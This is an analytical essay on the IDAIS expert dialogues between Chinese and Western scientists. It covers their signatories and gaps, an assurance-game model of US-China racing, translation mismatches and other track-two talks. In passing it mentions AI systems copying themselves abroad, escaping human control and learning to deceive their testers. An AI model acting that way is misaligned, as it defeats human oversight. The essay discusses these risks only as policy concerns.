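Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta is on any of the four lists. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advises Elon Musk's xAI but runs a non-profit. Several large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, are missing too. The Chinese signatories tend to be more senior in their companies than Bowman, whose listed title is "Member of Technical Staff", and so better placed to act on what they sign.

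The missing companies do attend other meetings. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all sent representatives to a Singapore government conference on AI safety in April 2025, according to Euronews (2025). That conference produced a list of research priorities, which is easier for a company to accept than mandatory audits or the termination of its products.

Employees also sign stronger texts. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* records that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open petition for binding limits. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatures on a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees had signed, almost a quarter of them (267) anonymously, which signatories to an IDAIS statement can't do.

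The organisers may not have invited anyone from the three American companies, or people may have come and not signed, or their employers may have stopped them. Without invitation lists, outsiders can't tell which. Company signatures would have a drawback, since a text approved by OpenAI's lawyers would probably contain weaker demands on OpenAI. But the Oxford signatories told leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, with no one employed by a leading developer among them to explain what that would involve.

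### Eight countries

Apart from the organisers' staff, the signatories' known institutions are in eight countries: China, the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore. One more signatory worked for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. IDAIS has had no signatory based in Japan, South Korea, Russia or the Middle East. The first Pugwash meeting was smaller than most of these dialogues but had participants from ten countries, including Japan, the only country that had been attacked with nuclear weapons.

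For some purposes, the absence of other nationalities matters little. If the aim is to stop American and Chinese developers from racing each other, the United States and China have to agree, and including ten more nationalities would not make a deal between them more likely.

But the signatories have also proposed rules for everyone else. Under the Beijing plan to tie market access to regulation, a Brazilian or Nigerian start-up might lose foreign customers because its government could not afford a good enough regulator. Nobody based in Brazil or Nigeria signed the plan, and a signatory from either country would probably have asked who would pay for the regulator. Governments and other groups divided over this question in the United Nations consultation that Brookings described, so it is a real difference of priorities and not just a matter of representation.

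### Two of the three "godfathers"

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have signed IDAIS statements. LeCun, who has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, did not sign any of the first four.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also absent. They are computer scientists well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive slowly. Both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so they are willing to work with people who disagree with them.

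Some people with power share the sceptics' view. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that delegates at the February 2025 summit heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. A minister who believed this would learn from an IDAIS statement that Hinton disagrees, but not how Hinton would answer LeCun.

Other critics agree that AI is dangerous but would focus on different dangers. The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026) is the Chinese version of a declaration by AI experts, Nobel laureates and former national leaders. It covers the use of commercial AI in weapons, mass surveillance, discrimination, and data centres that use up water in dry regions. Its signatories wanted "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects, and they called for a more inclusive global dialogue. Mary Robinson, who signed in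 Venice, is one of the Elders, so the two camps overlap.

### The already concerned

There is considerable merit to the complaint that IDAIS gathers people who were already worried about AI and then publishes their concerns. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories to the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, issued by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs. Max Tegmark, who signed the IDAIS statements in Oxford and Shanghai, is president of the institute that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Yi Zeng, who signed three IDAIS statements, had also signed both of those texts, and he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

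Organisers looking for Chinese experts to discuss extreme risks in 2023 had few to choose from. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president signed in Venice, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s, and these scientists would have been hard to leave out.

Some IDAIS signatories are also involved in other AI safety initiatives. At least eight sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and the Global Call for AI Red Lines includes Tang, Gleave and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. A government adviser who sees similar warnings from these three bodies should check the names before treating them as independent opinions.

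Still, signatories who were already worried about AI aren't necessarily biased. Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing neural networks before they began to warn about them, and people who have studied a hazard are often more worried about it than people who haven't. The complaint also applies less to Zhang Peng and Li Hang, who were new to such warnings, according to AI Safety in China. Outsiders could therefore learn more from their signatures in Beijing than from Zeng's. But neither of them is on the Venice or Shanghai list, and ByteDance hasn't had a signatory since Beijing.

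### Why the organisers keep it small

The case for a small meeting rests on trust, speed and seniority. A group of thirty people contains 435 pairs, most of whom can talk at some point over three days, while a group of three hundred contains 44,850, most of whom would remain strangers. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosted the Oxford meeting, described its work as bringing people together for "frank conversations across divides", which are hard to have in a lecture hall.

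Drafting also gets slower as the group grows. If every participant has five minutes to comment on a text, a group of 30 needs two and a half hours and a group of 300 needs 25 hours. If the Beijing group had been ten times larger, it would not have finished its statement in a day.

The Chinese officials who came to hear the results in Beijing and Shanghai probably wanted to hear them from senior scientists like Yao and Hinton, who might not have come to a large open conference. However, IDAIS does not limit itself to senior scientists. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, has signed three of the four statements, as many as Hinton.

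These are good reasons for having 30 seats, but they don't determine who gets them. Giving two or three of them to experts from India, Kenya or Brazil would keep the meeting the same size. Participants would trust each other somewhat less while the newcomers settled in, but the Shanghai list had 11 first-time signatories and the group still agreed on a text. The missing countries look like the easiest gap in the lists to fill.

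Inviting sceptics would be harder. If LeCun came to a meeting on how to stop AI escaping human control, he might spend the first day arguing that the problem doesn't exist, and he would be unlikely to sign the statement. The organisers could reasonably limit the meeting to people who accept the premise and want to work out what to do, but then they can't use the resulting agreement as evidence for the premise. It might be better to have a sceptic attend the technical sessions without being asked to sign, so that the others would have to defend their evidence before writing the statement.

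### "Experts agree"

Hinton, Bengio and Yao have signed a warning about loss of control, which refutes the claim that only people who know nothing about AI take the idea seriously. One eminent believer would be enough to refute that claim, so it doesn't matter here how the organisers chose them.

The signatures can't show how common the view is among AI researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 senior AI researchers and only 5% of them fear a catastrophe. That is still 500 people, more than enough to fill a 30-person meeting without inviting a doubter. The published list could look the same if the true figure were 95%. Finding the proportion would require a survey of researchers who were not chosen for their opinions.

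The Venice signatories claimed more agreement among experts than their list of names could support. In the IDAIS statement, they wrote of systems that match and surpass human intelligence, "Experts agree these AI systems are likely to be developed in the ...", and added that many experts expected them imminently. The forecast was cautious and looks better now than it did in 2024. But "experts agree" is a claim about the whole field, and the following year Bengio described the timing of such systems as one of the field's largest disputes. The signatories could have written "we agree" instead, which would have been accurate and lost very little.

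Tegmark similarly read too much into the agreement in Singapore, which was about what researchers should study. He told Euronews that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and he credited Singapore's government with showing that they do. But people who want more research on deception in AI systems can still disagree completely about whether such deception will ever kill anyone.

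The signatories are even less able to speak for the public. None of the statements reports any attempt to ask ordinary people what risks they would accept. Input legitimacy would matter most if IDAIS could make rules, and it can't. A government that liked the one-third spending target would still have to get it through its own legislature, where companies, unions and voters could object. But the signatories can influence which proposals reach that stage. A Chinese official can spend an afternoon hearing about self-copying AI from Hinton, one of the most famous scientists alive, while nobody arranges such meetings with officials for people who live beside a data centre and are running short of water.

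## What does a signature from both sides of the US-China divide prove?

When Chinese and Western scientists sign the same statement, they show that some senior researchers in both places share a worry and can agree on what to do about it. The organisers of these dialogues hope for more, because they think each country will accept precautions more readily once it knows that the other country's experts want them. Simple arithmetic suggests that they are right about some safety measures and wrong about others.

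### Racing because the other side will

According to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), people discussing AI safety often argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, took a similar view in September 2026, when he said the country could not halt AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). MIRI records that Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore.

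A two-player game makes the reasoning exact. Each country either takes care or races. The table shows one country's points, which are invented for illustration.

| | The other country is careful | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both are careful. A country that is careful alone gains nothing, because it falls behind and still has to live with whatever its rival builds. A country that races alone takes the lead but also faces the risks of a hastily built system.

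Let *p* be the chance that the other country is careful. Taking care is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A country that puts the chance at 60% will race, because racing is worth 2.6 and care 2.4. At 70%, it will be careful, because care is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. Its goals are the same in both cases, and only its expectation of its rival has changed.

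Game theorists call this an assurance game. The same table applies to both countries, so each will be careful only if it thinks the other probably will be, and each side's confidence depends on the other's. A public statement signed by people from both countries could therefore raise both sides' confidence at once.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because leaders think the winner would dominate the world economy. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, so being careful is worth more only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + 3*p*. That requires *p* to be more than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a country that was certain its rival would be careful would get 5 by racing and only 4 by being careful, so reassurance wouldn't change its choice, however many eminent people provided it.

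Scientists might still help by changing what leaders expect to gain from racing alone. Suppose they convince a government that a country racing alone has a 40% chance of losing control of its system and ending up with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 60% of 5, or 3, and the two-thirds rule applies again. Warning leaders of this risk may be the more valuable use of a joint statement, since computer scientists know more about how AI systems fail than about what foreign governments intend.

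A country can have good reason to take some precautions without reassurance from its rival. If being careful alone is worth 2 instead of 0 in the original game, care is worth 2 + 2*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so care is better whenever there is any chance that the other country will join in. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably one such precaution, because it protects a country from its own criminals whatever its rival does. The China specialist Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, expects the most important measures to be domestic for now, and thinks it unlikely that either government will act because the other has promised to. If so, the assurance argument matters mainly for measures that a country would regret taking alone, such as delaying its most capable model.

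### What the other government will do

In this game, *p* is the chance that the other country's government and developers will be careful, but the signatures come from scientists. How much the signatures should change *p* depends on whether the scientists would have signed even if their government and developers weren't going to be careful.

Suppose, again with invented percentages, that an American official thinks Beijing is equally likely to be careful or to race. She also thinks Chinese scientists would sign a joint warning 90% of the time if their government meant to be careful, and 60% of the time if it meant to race, because a statement commits the government to nothing. Out of 100 such situations, she would see signatures in 45 of the 50 careful ones and 30 of the 50 racing ones. After seeing signatures, she should therefore put the chance that Beijing will be careful at 45 out of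 75, or 60%, which is too low to justify American caution. If she thought a government that meant to race would usually stop its scientists from signing, so that they signed only 30% of the time, the chance would be 45 out of 60, or 75%, which is high enough. Whether the signatures justify caution can therefore depend on how much control she believes Beijing has over its scientists.

A country that plans to race also has a reason to seem careful. In the original game, it earns 3 if its rival takes care and 2 if its rival races, so it gains by encouraging its rival to take care. If a government would allow a statement whatever its plans, a rival learns very little about those plans from the statement. The rival would learn much more from an action that requires a sacrifice, such as letting foreign experts test a new model before its release.

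On the organisers' side, Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, not only from signatures. They also advised organisers to make sure that participants understood the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise, if a Chinese participant spoke sincerely but had no power over their laboratory, an American might feel betrayed when the laboratory ignored what the participant had said.

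### How free are the Chinese signatories?

Several Chinese signatories are close to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, now leads a Tsinghua centre that has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who signed two of the first three IDAIS statements, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes both careers and adds that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Zhang HongJiang, who signed the first three statements, was the founding chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety.

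One objection is that Chinese scientists can sign only what Beijing will tolerate, much as Soviet scientists at Pugwash were limited by Moscow. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists. A Western reader can't easily tell whether a Chinese signatory believes every sentence, or whether someone in Beijing approved the text first.

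At least the concern about losing control of AI seems to be the Chinese scientists' own rather than a repeated official line, because they voiced it before the country's leadership did. Andrew Yao began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020. In 2021, a science ministry committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) points out that Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative used very similar words two years later.

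Chinese scientists also disagree with each other in public, which would be odd if the government were scripting their speeches. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". At the same event Gao Wen, who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, described artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as a distant possibility.

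The constraints probably affect what signatories leave out more than what they say. A Chinese professor can evidently warn about losing control of AI without getting into trouble, but could hardly sign a protest against Beijing's use of AI to censor its citizens. So a Chinese signature on a warning about loss of control is reasonably good evidence that the signatory is worried. But readers can't infer a signatory's view of censorship from the lack of a warning about it, because the signatory would have stayed silent either way.

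### The same ties carry the message

Defenders of the format can reply that a Chinese scientist with no official connections would be freer but less useful. According to Sheehan, senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, because they fill the government's advisory bodies while company executives mostly keep out of public debate. Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise. If a meeting convinces Yao that AI systems are learning to deceive their testers, he has a better chance of telling someone important than most professors in California do.

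The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association is an example of this channel working. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute to be considered for an invitation. According to Sheehan, Chinese experts who cared about safety pressed the government to create one. After months of debate, the government settled for an association of existing organisations. It launched in Paris in February 2025, with Yao and Xue among its leading figures.

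That was a real success for the scientists, but it may commit the state to very little. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. They found few signs that the association would test Chinese models itself or impose rules on their developers. Sheehan, who has mapped the Chinese AI bureaucracy, says the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power have little experience of talking to foreigners or little interest in doing so. The ties are good enough to get a warning heard in Beijing, but officials there will weigh it against economic growth.

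If Beijing can stop its scientists from signing joint statements on AI risk, their signatures show that it didn't object strongly enough to do so. This is only weak evidence of the government's views, but the signature of an entirely independent Chinese scientist would provide none.

### One word for safety and security

Even sincere signatories could be agreeing to different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese document about *anquan* may concern runaway AI, hackers or politically sensitive chatbot answers. The word often appears with *kekong*, "controllable", which an American engineer would probably take to mean that people can switch the system off. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of principles that included making AI safe or secure, and controllable. Senior Party leaders used a similar phrase, "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan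 thinks that for years they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* in July 2026, says "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

The China Media Project makes the strongest case that the two sides mean different things by AI risk. It examined standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats Uyghur cultural preservation as a possible threat to national unity. When the project asked three Chinese models to recommend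 Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none. Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist have both signed IDAIS statements.

This is good evidence that Chinese regulators use "AI safety" to cover censorship, but not that they use it only for censorship. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and listed this alongside food safety, drug safety and protection against biological hazards. It mentioned AI-generated content in a separate section, so Sheehan concludes that "safety" there did not mean censorship. By September 2025, a Chinese standards body had published a framework that shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

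Xi spoke of the need to forestall "loss of control" over AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. DigiChina's contributors disagreed about how significant this was. Arcesati noted that it was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, but she was not sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a meaningful shift and linked it to the progress of Chinese models, since a country has more reason to worry about frontier AI as its own models approach that level.

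The ambiguity matters for the assurance game because each country has to be able to tell whether the other is being careful. Suppose both governments promise to make AI safe. China then tests its models for forbidden political answers, and the United States tests its own for help with weapons. Each could believe it had kept the promise and still appear to the other to be racing. The IDAIS red lines mostly avoid this problem because they describe behaviour. For example, whether a model has copied itself to another computer does not depend on how anyone translates *anquan*.

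### The London statement in two languages

The London declaration of April 2026 is a good test of whether both sides signed the same text, because Tsinghua AIR published the English and Chinese versions on one page. It labels the English version as the original and the Chinese as the official translation. The two match closely in most places, and both contain all the recommendations. The table lists differences that could affect a reader's understanding.

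| Subject | English original | Chinese, translated back into English |
|---|---|---|
| What states should commit to | "prevention efforts" | Working together to prevent these threats |
| Which systems can already carry out attacks that took specialists weeks | "some frontier AI systems" | Frontier AI systems |
| Non-state actors | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Actors without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and economic gain |
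| The least capable attackers | Those with "minimal capacity" | Those with extremely limited resources |
| The capacity each leading country should build to evaluate models | "domestic" | *Zizhu*: independent, or self-reliant |
| Significant damage from cyberattacks in the coming year | "likely" | Possible |
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

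The difference between the English and Chinese definitions of non-state actors could matter in practice. A private company that breaks into foreign networks on contract for a ministry would count under the English footnote, because it is a non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, but not under the Chinese one, because a government has authorised it. If the two countries agreed to share information about AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors, American officials working from the English text might ask for details about such a company, and Chinese officials working from the translation could reply that the agreement didn't cover it.

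"Domestic" also differs slightly from *zizhu*, or "self-reliant". A domestic testing centre could rely on foreign software and advice, but a self-reliant one suggests doing without foreigners. Chinese officials often pair *zizhu* with "controllable" when they talk about replacing foreign technology, so the Chinese phrase may sound more like industrial policy than the signatories intended. In the first row, the Chinese wording is the more cooperative one, because it calls for states to work together while the English would allow them to prevent attacks separately.

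Haste seems a better explanation for these differences than an attempt to mislead. The participants had three days to agree on a long text, and a second bilingual reader would have caught differences like these. A translator with a political purpose would have pushed the text in one direction, but the changes go both ways. The Chinese version is gloomier than the English where it calls some damage hard to avoid, but milder where it changes "likely" damage to possible damage.

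Guest and colleagues had warned about this in 2023. They cited cases in which slight mistranslations of Chinese documents led Americans to misunderstand Chinese AI policy, and suggested that experts from both countries write a shared glossary. A similar glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists cooperate on nuclear security. An IDAIS glossary could start with "non-state actor" and "controllable".

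### Would an open letter do as well?

Scientists in China can sign a warning about AI without attending a closed meeting. Chinese academics and industry leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023, five months before the first IDAIS meeting, and Tang Jie and Brian Tse signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. If the purpose is only to show that worried experts exist in both countries, open letters already do this with much less effort.

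Some of the detailed demands were public too. In the October 2023 paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Yao and Xue joined Hinton and Bengio in asking major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Sheehan says that Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the Oxford meeting shortly after the paper appeared. The Oxford signatories then made the same demand, so they can't have needed a private discussion to think of it or to find Chinese support for it.

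Joint drafting mainly adds agreement on what a statement means. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. Two people could sign without discovering that one takes "controllably" to mean obedience to the state and the other takes it to mean an off switch. People who write a rule together are more likely to discover such differences. The Beijing group, for instance, had to agree on when a system may copy itself.

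In the assurance game, joint drafting helps define what counts as careful. An open letter can raise each side's estimate of how worried the other is. From a jointly drafted text, each side can also learn what the other's experts would accept as a precaution, so a government that took it would have some reason to expect recognition in return. The London footnotes show that the method isn't perfect, since a definition of non-state actors was mistranslated, but an open letter would not have included such a definition at all.

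A second benefit, which is harder to see from outside, is that participants who spend an afternoon arguing over a sentence learn why a Chinese or American colleague objects to it, and can later explain the objection to officials at home. If they just signed a letter, they would learn only that other people signed it. A group could publish its drafts and still get most of this benefit, so privacy matters only because some participants, probably including the Chinese ones, would otherwise hold back.

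### September 2026

In September 2026, Chinese officials had a chance to show what they thought of Western warnings about AI. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk made similar appeals that weekend. But Amodei also asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China, and argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed.

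China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On the 14th, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering would only hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*).

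Guo's words in Chinese, as published by the business news outlet Yicai (2026), mean "spreading various threat narratives". A reporter had asked him about American AI companies that described China's progress in AI as a threat to the United States, so he was probably complaining about people who call China dangerous. The English translation, "fear-mongering", sounds like a dismissal of any warning about AI itself.

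Guo's remarks the next day support the narrower reading. Asked about the calls for a slowdown and how China assessed the risks, he said it was important to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He also pointed out that the Chinese authorities had just released a new version of their AI safety framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The new version came out on the same day as the fear-mongering remark.

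Still, Chinese officials seem to rank the dangers differently. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the risks of AI on 13 September. Catherine Thorbecke reports in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he worried most about social stability, which deepfakes and foreign influence operations could damage, and then about cyberthreats. He did not mention human extinction. Cyberthreats are close to the main subject of the London statement, but the London signatories did not discuss social stability.

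Scepticism extends beyond officials. Lily Kuo writes in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. She suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. This is a reporter's impression, not a survey, but it would explain why warnings like Yao's have not caused more alarm. The Chinese signatories of the Beijing red lines presumably have less confidence in such a response, since a system that had already copied itself abroad would survive a shutdown in China.

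By November, the reaction in China was less negative than the first headlines had suggested. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan would work. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier AI and interested in slowing it down.

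Someone can think that the danger is real and also that a particular American company has a commercial reason to talk about it. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, is an example. According to MIRI, Xiao argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to address the existential risks of AI. In the Global Times report on Amodei's essay, Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

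A jointly drafted statement is well suited to answering that kind of doubt. Amodei could put a safety proposal and a request for chip controls in the same essay because no Chinese colleague had to sign it. At an IDAIS meeting, the Chinese participants would have refused the chip controls, so Chinese newspapers could not have objected to the statement on those grounds. But joint drafting does less to persuade people who doubt that a slowdown would work. They want to know how anyone would check that a rival had slowed down, and the signatories were still asking for research on that question when they met in Venice.

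## How do other international talks among AI experts differ?

Chinese and Western experts began discussing AI behind closed doors at least four years before the first IDAIS meeting. Most of these talks have been about weapons and foreign policy, and few have ended with a public appeal. Much larger groups have also written documents on AI safety. In April 2026, Chinese and American scholars discussed the dangers of AI in front of an audience in Washington.

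### From eight dialogues to twelve

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), Concordia AI counted eight China-Western dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two, including IDAIS, were mainly about frontier AI safety. The United States and China alone had at least 40 dialogues on all subjects. Most people at the AI dialogues were experts on foreign policy or the military, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives or biosecurity specialists. So IDAIS was unusual for inviting so many computer scientists, as well as for its public statements.

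The former US diplomat Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Concordia AI's count of dialogues had reached 12 by about September 2026. Some of this growth is probably real. Siddiqui and colleagues had also noted an increase by January 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) dates the first China-Western talks on AI and biology to 2024. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, because the 2024 count included track 1.5 dialogues, while Kimmel describes all 12 as track two.

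### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online, according to participants in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Each institution has its own team, and many members return. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, led the American side. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropy founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, supports the dialogue.

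According to Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, the participants agreed to keep the talks private at first and published nothing for a few years. By contrast, IDAIS published its first statement 11 days after its first meeting ended.

In the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI can fail. His reasoning resembles the assurance game. Suppose American officials believe China's experts don't know that a targeting system can mistake an airliner for a bomber. The officials will expect China to use such systems without safeguards and may be tempted to rush their own. A Chinese memo describing that failure removes one reason to rush, though it doesn't show that the Chinese military will act on that knowledge.

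The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused an accident. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and worked through how a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon might escalate. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most.

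The dialogue's main public product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said the teams were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the AI terms, said that with a phrase like "meaningful human control", the group wanted to look for a shared definition and to learn why the two sides understood it differently. Concordia AI describes the result as parallel glossaries. This format can show where the two sides differ, which a consensus statement tends to hide.

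Participants have also disagreed in public. At the 2025 event, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao described a fierce debate within China about whether it would arrive soon. The Venice statement uses the phrase "experts agree" and does not mention that debate.

Most of the dialogue's participants are security specialists, so they can't claim to speak for AI scientists. Instead, they claim to understand how both governments think and to have tested an idea against each other's objections.

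### The nuclear agreement of November 2024

Participants have linked the Brookings dialogue to a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, who affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said the experts had agreed on this aim in their own talks and were proud that the presidents "endorsed this principle". Forrest went further and said the progress came from publishing the glossary.

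Forrest's version is hard to believe, because the glossary came out only three months before the Lima meeting and agreeing on definitions is a much smaller step than getting two presidents to make a commitment. Kahl was more careful, describing an agreement among experts and then one between presidents, and leaving his audience to infer any link between them.

Concordia AI instead credits the official US-China talks on AI, which began in May 2024, and Kimmel mentions that the two governments worked on nuclear command and control that year. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the May meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026). If he is right, the meeting is unlikely to have led to a breakthrough, but Hass also takes part in the unofficial channel that has been credited instead.

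The principle was not new to the US government either, which had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The main change was therefore China's willingness to say something similar jointly. Chinese experts who had spent five years discussing such scenarios with Americans could have helped bring that about, but no Chinese official seems to have said publicly that they did.

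Historians have a letter in which Khrushchev named the scientists behind the idea for the black boxes of 1962. No comparable evidence seems to be public for the Lima agreement, and the format of the talks makes such evidence unlikely. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said that track two lets experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". A government that wants deniability will avoid recording where an idea came from. The dialogue probably made the agreement easier to reach, but the public record can't show whether the presidents would have agreed without it.

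### Talks without a text

Some organisers publish almost nothing. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. There was no joint statement, and the public learned about the talks only months later, from the newspaper. This may be part of the reason the companies came, since a company faces much less legal risk when there is nothing to sign. Nobody from OpenAI signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

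More recently, in October 2026, a delegation of Chinese safety experts from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026).

In May 2024, around the time American and Chinese officials were holding their first formal talks on AI, another unofficial group met in Thailand. Two American participants described the meeting in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who stayed anonymous. They asked the site not to publish until the meeting was over, and the article does not name an organiser. It was plausibly INHR, which runs its own series of AI dialogues, because the Thailand group planned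 to take up chemical and biological weapons next and Concordia AI records that INHR added biology to its series that year.

The anonymous official said that the Chinese participants had originally wanted to discuss broad principles, but that an exercise about an imaginary conflict between Green-Land and Blue-Land helped change their minds. In the exercise, an error in a weapon's algorithm caused it to kill a pilot from the other country. The group quickly realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how carefully it had tested the system. They then drafted standards for testing weapons and for investigating accidents, so that a country would fix a faulty weapon before putting it back into service. This is an American account of what the Chinese learned, but the standards are more practical than a list of principles would have been. The website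 China-US Focus also argues that unofficial talks on military AI work best when they focus on practice, and that simulations are especially valuable.

Privacy also kept some ugly remarks out of the news at the time. During a discussion of error rates, a Chinese official suggested that 75% safety would be enough and asked whether failure meant "one dead American". The American who told this story thought the remark might have been a joke. If a newspaper had quoted the official by name the next morning, both governments might have had to respond.

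The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. A participant told DefenseScoop that without track two dialogues, AI probably would not have been among the seven outcomes of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023. This claim is weaker evidence than Kahl's account of Lima, because the participant was anonymous and gave no example of an official taking up the idea.

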